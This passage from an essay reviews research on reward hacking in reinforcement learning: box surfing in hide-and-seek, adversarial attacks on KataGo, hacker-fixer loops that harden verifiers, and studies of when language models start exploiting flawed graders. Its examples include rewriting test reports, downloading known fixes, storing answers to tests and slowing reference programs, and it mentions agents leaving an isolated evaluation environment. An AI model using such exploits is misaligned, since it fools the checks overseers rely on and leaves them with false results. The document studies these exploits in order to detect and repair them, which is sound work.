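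The ring suggests how self-play can miss a simple weakness. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither player has a reason to defend or attack it. The game then rarely reaches the capture that would correct the mistake. A separate attacker does not share the network's error, so it can target the ring.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Because the transformer was defeated, Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause. They think self-play is a likely cause, but they don't rule out a problem with deep learning more generally.

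More training does remove some weaknesses. An attack that Wang and colleagues developed against an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later versions, and the attack on the final version worked poorly against the early one. An agent can apparently lose old weaknesses and acquire new ones as it trains, so a test of one saved version provides little information about the next.

Training against more varied opponents also helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two-player methods, including leagues and policy-space response oracles, which train agents against a growing collection of strategies. Almost all the resulting agents were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against every one of them.

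### How far the comparison with box surfing goes

The rules of Go worked correctly when KataGo lost its ring of stones, because capturing surrounded groups is central to the game. One can therefore object that the weakness is a flaw in KataGo and is not evidence about flawed environments.

The objection is correct that the two problems need different remedies. A better Go player would defend the ring without any change to the rules. New agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek could still surf on boxes, however skilled they were, until someone changed the move action or the grabbing rule. KataGo's defeats also don't help estimate how many simulators contain exploits.

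Ordinary self-play eventually discovered box surfing, whereas finding the ring took a separately trained attacker. If anything, the KataGo case shows that an exploit can remain unused throughout a very long run, and that searching for it directly may take only a fraction of the compute. It therefore provides no evidence that a longer run will reveal a hidden exploit.

The objection is weaker when the question is what can be inferred from a quiet run. In both cases, a more rewarding strategy was possible all along, but the agents' usual play did not lead to it. Reward and behaviour can look equally stable whether the unused strategy exploits the physics or the opponent.

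Whether an opponent counts as a player or as part of the environment also depends on who is learning. In Gleave's equation, the frozen victim is part of the attacker's environment. If a team trains agents against a fixed copy of KataGo to teach them good Go, the ring attack becomes an exploit of the training environment.

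## How such exploits are detected and repaired during training

Box surfing emerged during ordinary training, so the hide-and-seek team only had to notice it. A team in that position can track the reward, skill ratings, and statistics on how agents handle objects, and it can watch the games. Baker and colleagues discuss all four methods, but a new strategy can go unnoticed with any of them.

### Measurements in the hide-and-seek run

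The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes against surfing, so the average alone did not show that they had found a defence. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* attributes the decline to teams of one or two hiders, which often ran out of time to lock the boxes. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

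Skill ratings such as Elo, which chess players use, compare a policy with its older versions. If one player's rating is D points above another's, its expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of games. A rating can therefore show that the seekers have improved when the reward is level. But as Baker and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether a team has found something new or become better at something old. Seekers could gain 100 points by learning to surf or by climbing ramps more reliably.

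The team also recorded how far agents moved boxes and ramps, and how many objects they locked. These statistics reflected several stages well. Hiders moved and locked more boxes in the preparation phase when they learned to build forts, and ramps moved more in the main phase when seekers learned to use them. Box surfing produced only a slight rise in box movement during the main phase. The statistic measures distance without direction, and a box that a seeker drags counts the same as one it rides. Averaging also hides rare behaviour. If surfing doubled box movement in 5 per cent of games, the average would rise by 5 per cent.

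Watching games reveals behaviour that the metrics do not show, provided it is common. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in a fraction f of games, an observer must watch about 3 ÷ f games. That means 300 games for a behaviour that occurs in one game in a hundred, and three million for one in a million. OpenAI expects such observation to become harder as environments grow.

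A program that counted seekers holding a box while standing on it would have identified surfing exactly, but only someone who had already thought of surfing would write it. A more general physical check, such as flagging any agent that speeds up sideways while touching nothing, might have found the flaw earlier. The move action allowed this from the first game, so the check would have flagged an agent steering in mid-air after jumping from a ramp, long before seekers learned to surf.

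### Transfer tests at each stage

The team addressed these ambiguities with five transfer tests, which used a single agent and the same kinds of body and object as hide-and-seek. The researchers measured how a saved policy from each of the six stages did on each test. In most tests they trained the policy further on the new task. For Object Counting they froze the policy and trained only a small network to predict the answer from the policy's memory.

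| Test | Task | Results across the stages |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes go behind walls and report how many went each way | Best at stage one, then much worse |
| Lock and Return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then return to the start | Better at every stage, and 20 per cent better at stage six than at stage one |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in a hidden order, using ramps to move between rooms | Better as training progressed |
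| Construction From Blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Little relation to the stage |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Little relation to the stage |

The two construction tests did not detect strategies that the agents had already learned. Policies from stage one, before any agent used tools, did about as well as policies from later stages that built forts in every run. Because the tests missed such a large change, they were very unlikely to reveal the next one.

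The memory tests showed progress, but a steady rise in Lock and Return performance would have looked much the same whether or not the agents later learned box surfing. Only Sequential Lock had ramps, and it didn't reward agents for moving a box while standing on it.

Baker and colleagues designed the tests for abilities they thought agents might eventually acquire. Like the box-surfing counter, the tests therefore work only if the designer imagines the behaviour first. The results are still informative for comparing what agents had learned, which was the tests' purpose.

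### Repairing the environment

Once a team has noticed an exploit, it can penalise the behaviour, change the physics or remove an object that the exploit needs.

A penalty makes a behaviour less rewarding but leaves it possible. A hider gains 2 points per step by staying out of sight instead of being seen, so if OpenAI's 10-point penalty for leaving the play area applied only once, a hider could run away and recover the loss after five unseen steps. The penalty works as a deterrent if it applies at every step outside, which is the natural reading of the rule. In the simpler arena with one corner room, OpenAI also penalised agents that took an object outside, which would discourage both endless running and ramp removal. Penalties can fail outright, as the wall penalty did in the food protection game.

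Changing the physics can remove the exploit, but the obvious changes to the move action don't work. If agents can push themselves only while touching something, a seeker can still surf because it is touching the box. If agents must be touching the floor, surfing stops, but seekers can no longer push themselves up ramps.

A better repair would apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent stands on. Walking on the floor would stay the same because the floor doesn't move, but seekers could no longer propel a box while riding it, just as a real person couldn't. A loose ramp might also slide backwards as a seeker climbs it, so the designers would have to check that seekers could still learn to use ramps.

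Removing the ramps would be simpler and would certainly prevent surfing, but it would also eliminate ramp use and ramp defence, which were most of the experiment's purpose.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A repair also changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, called the resulting problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. When the AI plans to give people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. They then penalise a list of drugs, and the AI looks for one that isn't on it.

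Suppose the designers dislike the system's highest-scoring option and subtract a penalty that covers it from the quantity the system maximises. The new best option is often very similar to the old one, because whatever made the old one score well before the penalty also makes similar options score well.

Arbital gives three conditions under which blocking one exploit leads a system to a similar one. The system must search for whatever satisfies its goal, the domain must contain too many similar options for anyone to list, and the designers must lack a complete definition of what they want. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check every other square, but nobody can check every combination of movable objects in a simulated world.

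The hiders' ramp locking is a useful test because it acted as a repair within the game, with no change to the code. It stopped seekers from carrying a ramp to the shelter. In their next strategy, the seekers still climbed a ramp, got above the wall and jumped into the shelter, but they moved a box to the shelter instead of the ramp.

A system that compared all its options would have switched strategies as soon as the old one stopped working. The seekers had to find surfing by chance, which took 270 million episodes. Even the strategy that looks most similar to the old one may therefore take the learner many episodes to find, so a repair can seem successful for a long time.

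The hiders later began locking every box as well, and this defence held until the run ended some 40 million episodes later. That is a short test compared with the time seekers took to discover box surfing, but the defence might last because seekers that can't move any object have few strategies left to try.

One case that people judged similar after the fact is weak support for a general rule. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) provides more. The team trained groups of up to nine language-model agents to work together for a shared reward in 147 environments, many of them programming tasks. In some tasks, the agents had to fix an old bug in a public program, and they could find the published fix in the project's version history. The team removed the later history, but in one audit afterwards, agents downloaded the answer from GitHub in 24 of 66 attempts.

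The 24 attempts that used downloads scored 0.58 on average and the others 0.05, so downloads accounted for about 87 per cent of all the reward. Zarov and colleagues conclude that closing one route often shifted the exploit to another. They do not report the download rate before the repair, so the size of the shift is unknown.

Another task asked agents to write a C compiler. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the results in a table. The environment already renamed variables and changed the spacing to defeat such tables, but the agent stored each program in a form that ignored variable names and spacing. The table worked on all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt had scored 289. Stronger alterations made the table fail 98.6 per cent of the time. The complete repair is to generate new test programs for every submission,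 so that agents cannot store the results in advance.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied on Arbital that he didn't expect people to build advanced systems by maximising a goal and adding ad hoc penalties, because the approach looked doomed. He was writing about the goals of future AI systems, but people who build training environments do patch them one fault at a time. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes during their run. A later discussion, *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, includes the reply that people who write patches often know a system well enough to make the patches fairly general. The compiler task partly supports this, since its designers did find a general repair, but only after a narrower one had failed.

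### Training opponents to find weaknesses

A team can train agents to look for weaknesses instead of waiting for ordinary play to reveal them. The best-known example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Only three of the twelve learning agents in its training league were main agents, meant to become strong players.

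Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The team periodically reset both kinds to a network trained on human games, so that they would try different attacks. An exploiter didn't have to be a good all-round player. Its purpose, according to DeepMind (2019), was to expose the main agent's weaknesses so that the main agent could learn to correct them.

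In a smaller experiment with one map and one type of army, the main agents reached an Elo rating of 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. By the formula above, the 284-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings gives the agents trained with both kinds an expected score of 84 per cent against those trained without exploiters. In the full run, the main exploiters did worse against the main agents over time, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit.

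Every AlphaStar agent trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, so the nine exploiters that searched for weaknesses used three quarters of the hardware, or about 12,700 chip-days. Vinyals and colleagues also tested AlphaStar anonymously against human players, but they note that this test did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play.

Exploiters search for weaknesses in a policy, but they could also find faults in the environment, since they are rewarded for winning by any means. In hide-and-seek, an exploiter would still have had to discover surfing by chance. AlphaStar's exploiters began with skills learned from human games, and no such games existed for hide-and-seek.

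### Searching for exploits before training

Language models can search an environment for exploits without first learning to play it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 computer tasks and found exploits in 323 of the tasks (16 per cent).

One repair method uses three language-model agents. A hacker tries to get the reward without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier (the program that awards the reward) to block the exploit, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. These steps repeat until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

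The hacker can read the verifier's code, which makes it much better at finding exploits. On KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics processors, the verifier divides a reference program's running time by that of the submitted program. One hacker slowed down the reference program and obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Hackers that could read the code found this exploit twice, while models that couldn't read it failed to find it in 49 attempts. A similar agent with access to the hide-and-seek code might have noticed that the force that moves hiders and seekers is applied even when they are off the ground.

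The results on KernelBench also show how a search can stop too early. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacked each version of the verifier with or without hints from published exploits. A separate set of honest attempts tested whether the verifier still accepted real solutions.

| Verifier | Attacks with hints that succeed | Attacks without hints that succeed | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
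| Before repair | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Hacker cannot read the code, tasks don't share repairs | 52% | 20% | 98% |
| Full method, final version | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full method, after relaxing two repairs | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The hacker that couldn't read the code stopped after two rounds, although more than half of the attacks with hints still worked. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 61 per cent of its own attacks on that version of the verifier, the same rate as before the repairs. The hacker's failure to find more exploits was due more to its own limits than to the soundness of the verifier.

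The third row has the opposite problem, because the repairs blocked the standard way of submitting a program. Nobody noticed because Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution to save computation, and that solution didn't use the standard route. On Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, the team used a real solver. Attacks without hints fell from 39 to 17 per cent, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76 to 65 per cent.

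The KernelBench search took about a day for 100 tasks. Some faults can't be repaired in the verifier. For example, one task asks an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test system, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

A follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), also stops hardening when the budget runs out or the attacker no longer succeeds. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a longer search before training. Its attacking agent started with exploits from earlier experiments and found many new ones. Each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses, and the team continued until the agent found no exploit in any environment. The team kept checking during training because a changing policy could still find exploits the attacker had missed.

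### Audits during training

Zarov and colleagues had audited their environments before training began, but many kinds of fault first appeared in the agents' attempts. They examined 10,000 to 100,000 attempts every one to three days. Their programs searched for events that should never happen, such as a second final result in one attempt, and for known warning signs, such as an agent opening the grader's files. They also reconstructed the work behind the three highest scores in each environment.

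Identical scores were another warning sign. In a task to build an interpreter for a programming language, 53 of 225 attempts scored exactly 28.74 points. A program could earn that score by outputting "error" every time.

Checking scores would have worked less well in hide-and-seek, because a hider that stays hidden for the whole main phase earns 144 points whether it built a good fort or pushed the ramps through a wall. Auditors there have to examine how the agents earned their scores.

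Audits can also damage an environment. Zarov and colleagues had to correct 23 environments in which safeguards blocked honest work or the system hid results from the agents. They recommend testing a new safeguard on real attempts before letting it block anything.

*MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout training. With about 25,000 attempts per training step, that could still mean nearly 500 exploits per step. A grading model set the reward for confirmed cases to zero, so training did not reinforce them. For the larger of the two models, grading, which also assessed the quality of honest work, took 12.7 per cent of a 2.6 million dollar budget, or about 330,000 dollars.

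The 2 per cent figure includes only exploits that the grader recognised, and graders vary widely in accuracy. Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 environments in which their language-model judge had reported an exploit and found no false alarms, but this check did not measure how many exploits the judge missed. In another setting, a language-model judge identified malicious program repairs with only 55.4 per cent accuracy, according to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). That audit instead confirmed exploits by running them, which is more reliable but only works after someone has found the exploit.

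When the reward comes from a trained model instead of a fixed rule, an auditor can also detect exploits from that model's internal activity. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one policy to exploit the reward model and an auditor to recognise the exploits. The method wouldn't apply to hide-and-seek, because its reward is a fixed rule based on who can see whom.

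To measure how many exploits a detector misses, researchers need environments with known exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants exploits in existing environments so that a program can detect with certainty when an agent uses one. Suppose an audit finds 40 of 50 planted exploits and 12 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there are about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 natural exploits, and the audit has missed about three. That assumption would be unsafe for exploits like box surfing, which a designer is unlikely to think of planting because it depends on a combination of skills.

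## Tests of whether stronger optimisation brings out exploits

Researchers can test whether stronger optimisation brings out exploits by planting a flaw in an environment, varying how strongly training optimises for reward, and recording whether and when agents find the flaw. The hide-and-seek ablations did not test this, because they did not measure when box surfing emerged.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic attempt to test whether stronger optimisation brings out exploits. They trained agents only on a proxy reward, the quantity a designer measures, and scored them on a true reward, which stood for what the designer wanted. If the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, the agents are exploiting the difference between the two.

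### Nine flawed rewards

The study used four simulated tasks:

- In traffic control, the agent sets the acceleration of a few cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. The cars either join a highway from a ramp or pass through a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one.
- In the COVID task, the agent tightens, relaxes or keeps social-distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
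- In glucose control, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these tasks, with three kinds of error. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity that seems to capture the same idea, such as speed instead of journey time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area. The table shows what happened as the agents' networks grew.

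| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces journey time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| COVID | Penalty for ill health too small | misweighting | no | no |
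| COVID | Political cost left out | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting replaces score | ontological | no | no |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | ontological | yes | no |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. The researchers deliberately chose flawed proxies, so this proportion can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary reward would fail.

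Pan and colleagues mainly measured an agent's power by the size of its network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. They also checked the result in three other ways, each in one task. When traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about level and the true reward fell. When more COVID testing gave the agent better information, the true reward fell slightly. For the third check, they trained agents for longer in Riverraid.

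### Cars that stop on the ramp

In the clearest example, the designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which let the highway traffic move faster but kept the passengers in the stopped cars from getting any closer to their destinations.

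The paper plots the rewards without listing them, but invented figures show how the two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are 20 cars on a kilometre of highway and one on the ramp, and the simulation ends after 300 seconds:

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 20 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed (proxy) | 20.0 m/s | 21.0 m/s |
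| Journey time of the highway cars | 50 s | 45.5 s |
| Journey time of the ramp car | 50 s | 300 s |
| Average journey time (true aim) | 50 s | 57.6 s |

If N highway cars would all travel at speed v with the ramp car among them, and stopping it lets them go faster by d, then stopping raises the average speed whenever

N·(v + d) ÷ (N + 1) > v, or d > v ÷ N

With 20 cars at 20 metres per second, a gain of just over 1 metre per second is enough to offset one stranded car, while with five cars it would take more than 4. The flaw therefore matters most on a busy road, where one stranded car hardly affects the average speed.

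Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition, by analogy with physics. Agents with smaller networks merge and do well on both the proxy and the true reward. Once the network passes a certain size, the agents stop instead of merging, and the proxy jumps while the true reward drops. Someone who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have predicted the drop. It is unclear why stopping took a larger network, since standing still is simple.

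One of the researchers sorted 23 networks trained on this proxy into acceptable and problematic ones, and judged seven to be problematic. The team then tried to detect the problematic networks automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted network with only four hidden units. Random guessing scores 50 per cent on their measure. The three detectors scored between 53 and 71 per cent on this task, and each scored below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks tested.

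The other falls in true reward are more debatable. In the COVID task, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before hospitals filled up, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions are unpopular, but a public health official might prefer this policy. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Their treatment costs more overall if preventing one emergency visit takes more than about 4,200 extra units of insulin, at $1,350 per visit and $0.32 per unit.

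In Riverraid, agents found an exploit closer to those in hide-and-seek. Some agents that were rewarded for surviving without shooting used a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the game continues. Larger networks generally flew better and also raised the true score, so the table shows no fall in true score for this proxy, despite the exploit.

### Larger networks and longer training

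A phase transition of this kind is a difference between separately trained networks. It shows that the larger network found an exploit that the smaller one missed, but not when in its training the larger network began to use it. The smaller network might also have found the exploit with more time.

Only the Riverraid experiment varied the length of training. Its proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth flying. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but the true reward fell as training continued. According to the table, larger networks had not caused a fall with this proxy. The result is direct evidence of a flaw becoming harmful late in a run, though it comes from one game with one proxy.

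Early checks would have given little warning in most of the tasks. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 games, both for networks less than 1 per cent of the way through training and for trained ones. The correlation was usually strong early on and weaker, but still high, after training. It was negative only in the highway task with average speed as the proxy.

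Later comparisons of stronger and weaker models have had mixed results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two studies in which more capable language models generally exploited tests more often, though each found one model family that was an exception. It also cites a third study with the opposite result. Stronger and weaker models usually differ in their training data and safety training as well as their ability.

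Comparisons of related models isolate the effect of reinforcement learning better. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave identical tasks to DeepSeek-V3 and its sibling DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through more reinforcement learning, and found substantially more exploitation in R1-Zero. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning in a flawed environment and measured its behaviour on a separate coding test. The share of its passing solutions that exploited visible tests rose from 3 per cent before this training to 17 per cent afterwards. These results show that training increased exploitation, but they can't show when the increase happened, because each compares only two endpoints.

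Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents left an evaluation environment that was meant to be isolated. Because this happened in an evaluation of newer models, it shows an environment failing against stronger agents, not an exploit arising late in a training run.

### When language models begin to exploit a flaw

To find out when an exploit starts, researchers have to follow a model step by step in an environment that doesn't change. In these studies, a step is one update of the model after a batch of attempts. Most of the studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above their group's average.

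IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study with four deliberately flawed games. The team tracked how many steps a new exploit took to become a model's usual strategy. In one game, the model graded its own answers and auditors rarely checked. In another, a prompt's writing style indicated whether safe behaviour would be rewarded. Models discovered both exploits by chance, were rewarded, and then used them more and more.

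A third game scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference text. Each extra phrase a model copies raises its score slightly from the start, so this exploit should appear early, like the ball carrying in the penalty shoot-out. In the fourth game, models could alter the field that stored their own score.

IBM Research gives no step counts for any of the games, and it has weakened its claim about how reliably models find the flaws. *Capability Oriented Training Induced Alignment Risk*, the earlier version, states in its abstract that models "consistently" learn to exploit them. The conference version, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, changes this to "often".

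### How many rewards an exploit needs

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured the chance discoveries more closely. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Some judges accept worthless answers. One passed a lone "{" on 63 per cent of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61 per cent.

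For each such trick, the researchers calculated an exposure before training:

exposure = 256 × p × a

Here 256 is the number of attempts per step, p is the share of attempts in which the model produces the trick, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. The result is the expected number of times the trick earns a reward per step. As with box surfing, the important quantity is how often the behaviour occurs multiplied by how well it is rewarded.

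The original model produced the exploits only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on answers that included 14 of them, each in 0.3 to 4 per cent of the examples. They then trained it for 300 steps. They counted an exploit as established when its rate had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive evaluations, ten steps apart.

| Starting model | Problems | Runs | Runs with an exploit |
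|---|---|---|---|
| With tricks added | hard | 21 | 12 |
| With tricks added | easy | 12 | 0 |
| Without tricks | hard | 3 | 0 |

The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12 runs, but the trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Someone who audited only the judge would therefore have predicted the wrong exploit in the other six.

Each exploit had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. In a separate check with a judge designed to accept any answer in the wrong format, the exploit began at step 150, after about 300 accepted attempts.

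These figures allow a rough estimate for the original model. Even if a judge had accepted all 19 tricks, they would have earned

256 × 19 ÷ 174,760 ≈ 0.028 rewards per step

At that rate, 234 rewards would take about 8,400 steps and 804 would take about 29,000. The three runs without added tricks lasted only 300 steps, so we would expect them to show no exploit whether or not the judge was sound. These estimates could be too high, because reinforcement would make the trick more frequent as the rewards arrived, or too low, because learning to solve the problems properly might remove the trick altogether.

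Exposure doesn't explain why the easy problems were safe. Tricks with an exposure of up to 9.4 never took hold there, although 1.92 was enough on the hard problems. The difference comes from the comparison within each group. With eight attempts per problem, of which the judge accepts a share q, an accepted attempt has the advantage

√( 7(1 − q) ÷ 8q )

On hard problems, the judges accepted about a fifth of attempts, which gives an accepted attempt an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, which gives an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. A trick that fools the judges therefore gets a larger advantage when honest attempts usually fail. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference.

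Some runs then produced a second exploit. Lyu and colleagues ran a follow-up with two added tricks per model. In three of four runs with one type of pairing, the second trick took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, and had replaced it by step 300. It had low initial exposure, but the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first trick filled most of a group, honest failures no longer pulled down the group's average, and only a trick with a higher acceptance rate could still gain. The learner's own success created the reason to try something new, whereas in hide-and-seek the seekers were responding to the hiders' defence. These runs had no opponent and no change in the environment.

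When the team repeated two runs with the first exploit banned, another took hold in each, only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had.

### Differences between runs

Lyu and colleagues compared runs that differed in how often each trick appeared in the fine-tuning data, so chance is not the only reason their onset times vary. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) repeated runs with identical settings. They trained versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems, in 325 runs that averaged 232 steps.

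Each environment had one of two flaws. In the first, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() without showing it, and the reward program accepted any solution that passed a version of the function the model had written. In the second, the reward program ran only the examples printed in the prompt, so a model could store those answers instead of solving the problem. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts use the exploit.

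The team ran eight training recipes ten times each, using the larger model and the first flaw. They split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. The average error over 100 such splits shows how much luck affects the timing.

| Recipe | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random order, first shuffle | 17% |
| Random order, second shuffle | 28% |
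| Problems most prone to exploits first | 27% |
| Problems most prone to exploits last | 45% |
| Easiest problems first | 9% |
| 32 attempts per problem instead of 16 | 40% |
| 64 attempts per problem | 22% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% |

Even five complete runs can therefore be a poor guide to the next five. The zero in the last row probably comes from runs in which exploitation never became dominant, not from unusually regular runs. Deng and colleagues record a run's final step as its onset if it never reaches the threshold, so a set of such runs would produce a zero.

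A higher rate of exploitation before training didn't always bring an earlier onset. This seems to conflict with exposure's success as a predictor, but Lyu and colleagues mostly compared tricks that competed within the same run, whereas Deng and colleagues compared whole runs, which also differed in problem order and learning speed. With the second flaw, solutions that passed only the printed examples were mostly honest mistakes at the start. Clear cases of stored answers were much rarer then but came to dominate.

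Starting with the easiest problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions are left to compete with the exploit. This agrees with the result on hard maths problems. Making more attempts per problem also led to an earlier onset. If an exploit occurs in one attempt in a thousand, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1.6 per cent in 16 attempts and 6.2 per cent in 64. But using 64 attempts instead of 16 quadruples the number of attempts per step, so an onset at an earlier step may still have taken more attempts in total.

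The researchers also built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other outcome for each problem. It draws simulated attempts from these probabilities, updates the probabilities using rules learned from real runs, and repeats. After fitting it to ten runs of the small model, they predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11 per cent, less than half the error from five real runs. They also used the simulator to choose orders of problems that delayed onset by an average of 97 per cent compared with four simpler orders. Although the flaw was the same under every order, a run that ended at a fixed step could have looked sound under one order and badly flawed under another.

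Researchers may be able to predict an exploit before it becomes common. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a score calculated from the model's responses to questions about a fixed set of answers that earn a high proxy reward but fail the true test. The score rose about 40 steps before the exploit rate did. Among saved models that still exploited rarely, those with a higher score reached sustained exploitation sooner.

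A run of 300 steps with 256 attempts each has 76,800 attempts, far fewer than the number of games played before box surfing appeared. Because the models are already pretrained, these studies mainly measure how soon a model tries an exploit and how quickly reinforcement makes it more common.

### Exploits that stayed rare

A model may know about an exploit and still not use it. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models in coding environments with three known flaws. A program could pass by declaring itself equal to every expected answer, by exiting before the tests ran, or by rewriting the test report.

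The team first described the exploits in the prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to exploit the tests under most settings, although one run of Olmo with 32 billion parameters later stopped doing so. In a second set of runs, the prompt did not describe the exploits. Instead, the models were given about 70,000 invented documents about them before training. Each model had two of these runs. Both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests both times, but neither GPT-OSS model did so in either run.

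The GPT-OSS models were able to use the exploits, since all four learned them when a configuration error combined the documents with the descriptive prompt. Without the prompt, they presumably tried the exploits too rarely for training to reinforce them. Golechha and colleagues had already tried to make discovery easier for the models that had only read the documents. They increased the number of attempts per problem and loosened the limit on how far each update could raise an action's probability. A flaw can evidently go unexploited for a whole run even when researchers want the model to find it.

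In March 2026, OpenAI described part of a much larger training run, the reinforcement learning behind its reasoning model o3. The model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be graded, and in some tests it searched for a grader. Yet the rate of successful exploitation that OpenAI observed across all the training environments in that part of the run "remained very low". Growing attention to the reward therefore doesn't necessarily produce more exploits within the same period.

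OpenAI gives no figure for the rate, and an average over many environments could hide a few in which exploitation was common. Its count also depends on what its monitors recognised. More importantly, nobody planted the flaws in these environments, so it is unknown how many there were. A low rate could mean that the environments had few flaws or that the model had not yet found ways to exploit them.

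## The inference from early soundness to later soundness

A team whose agents have found few exploits would like to conclude that its environment is sound and will stay that way. The hide-and-seek case suggests an argument against drawing that conclusion:

1. An environment can contain an exploit that no agent has yet used.
2. Further training, or a stronger agent, changes which behaviours agents reach.
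3. So the absence of exploits so far says little about their absence later.
4. So a check with weaker agents does not show that an environment is sound for stronger ones.

Statements 1 and 2 are premises, and statements 3 and 4 are conclusions. Statement 4 is modest, because an environment that nobody has shown to be sound may still be sound. Statement 3 is harder to defend, because "little" is a claim about quantity.

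### Earlier versions of the argument

Garrabrant (2018) described the general idea in *Robustness to Scale*, nineteen months before OpenAI published the hide-and-seek experiment. He called an AI system robust to scaling up if its good behaviour doesn't depend on it being too weak to do anything else.

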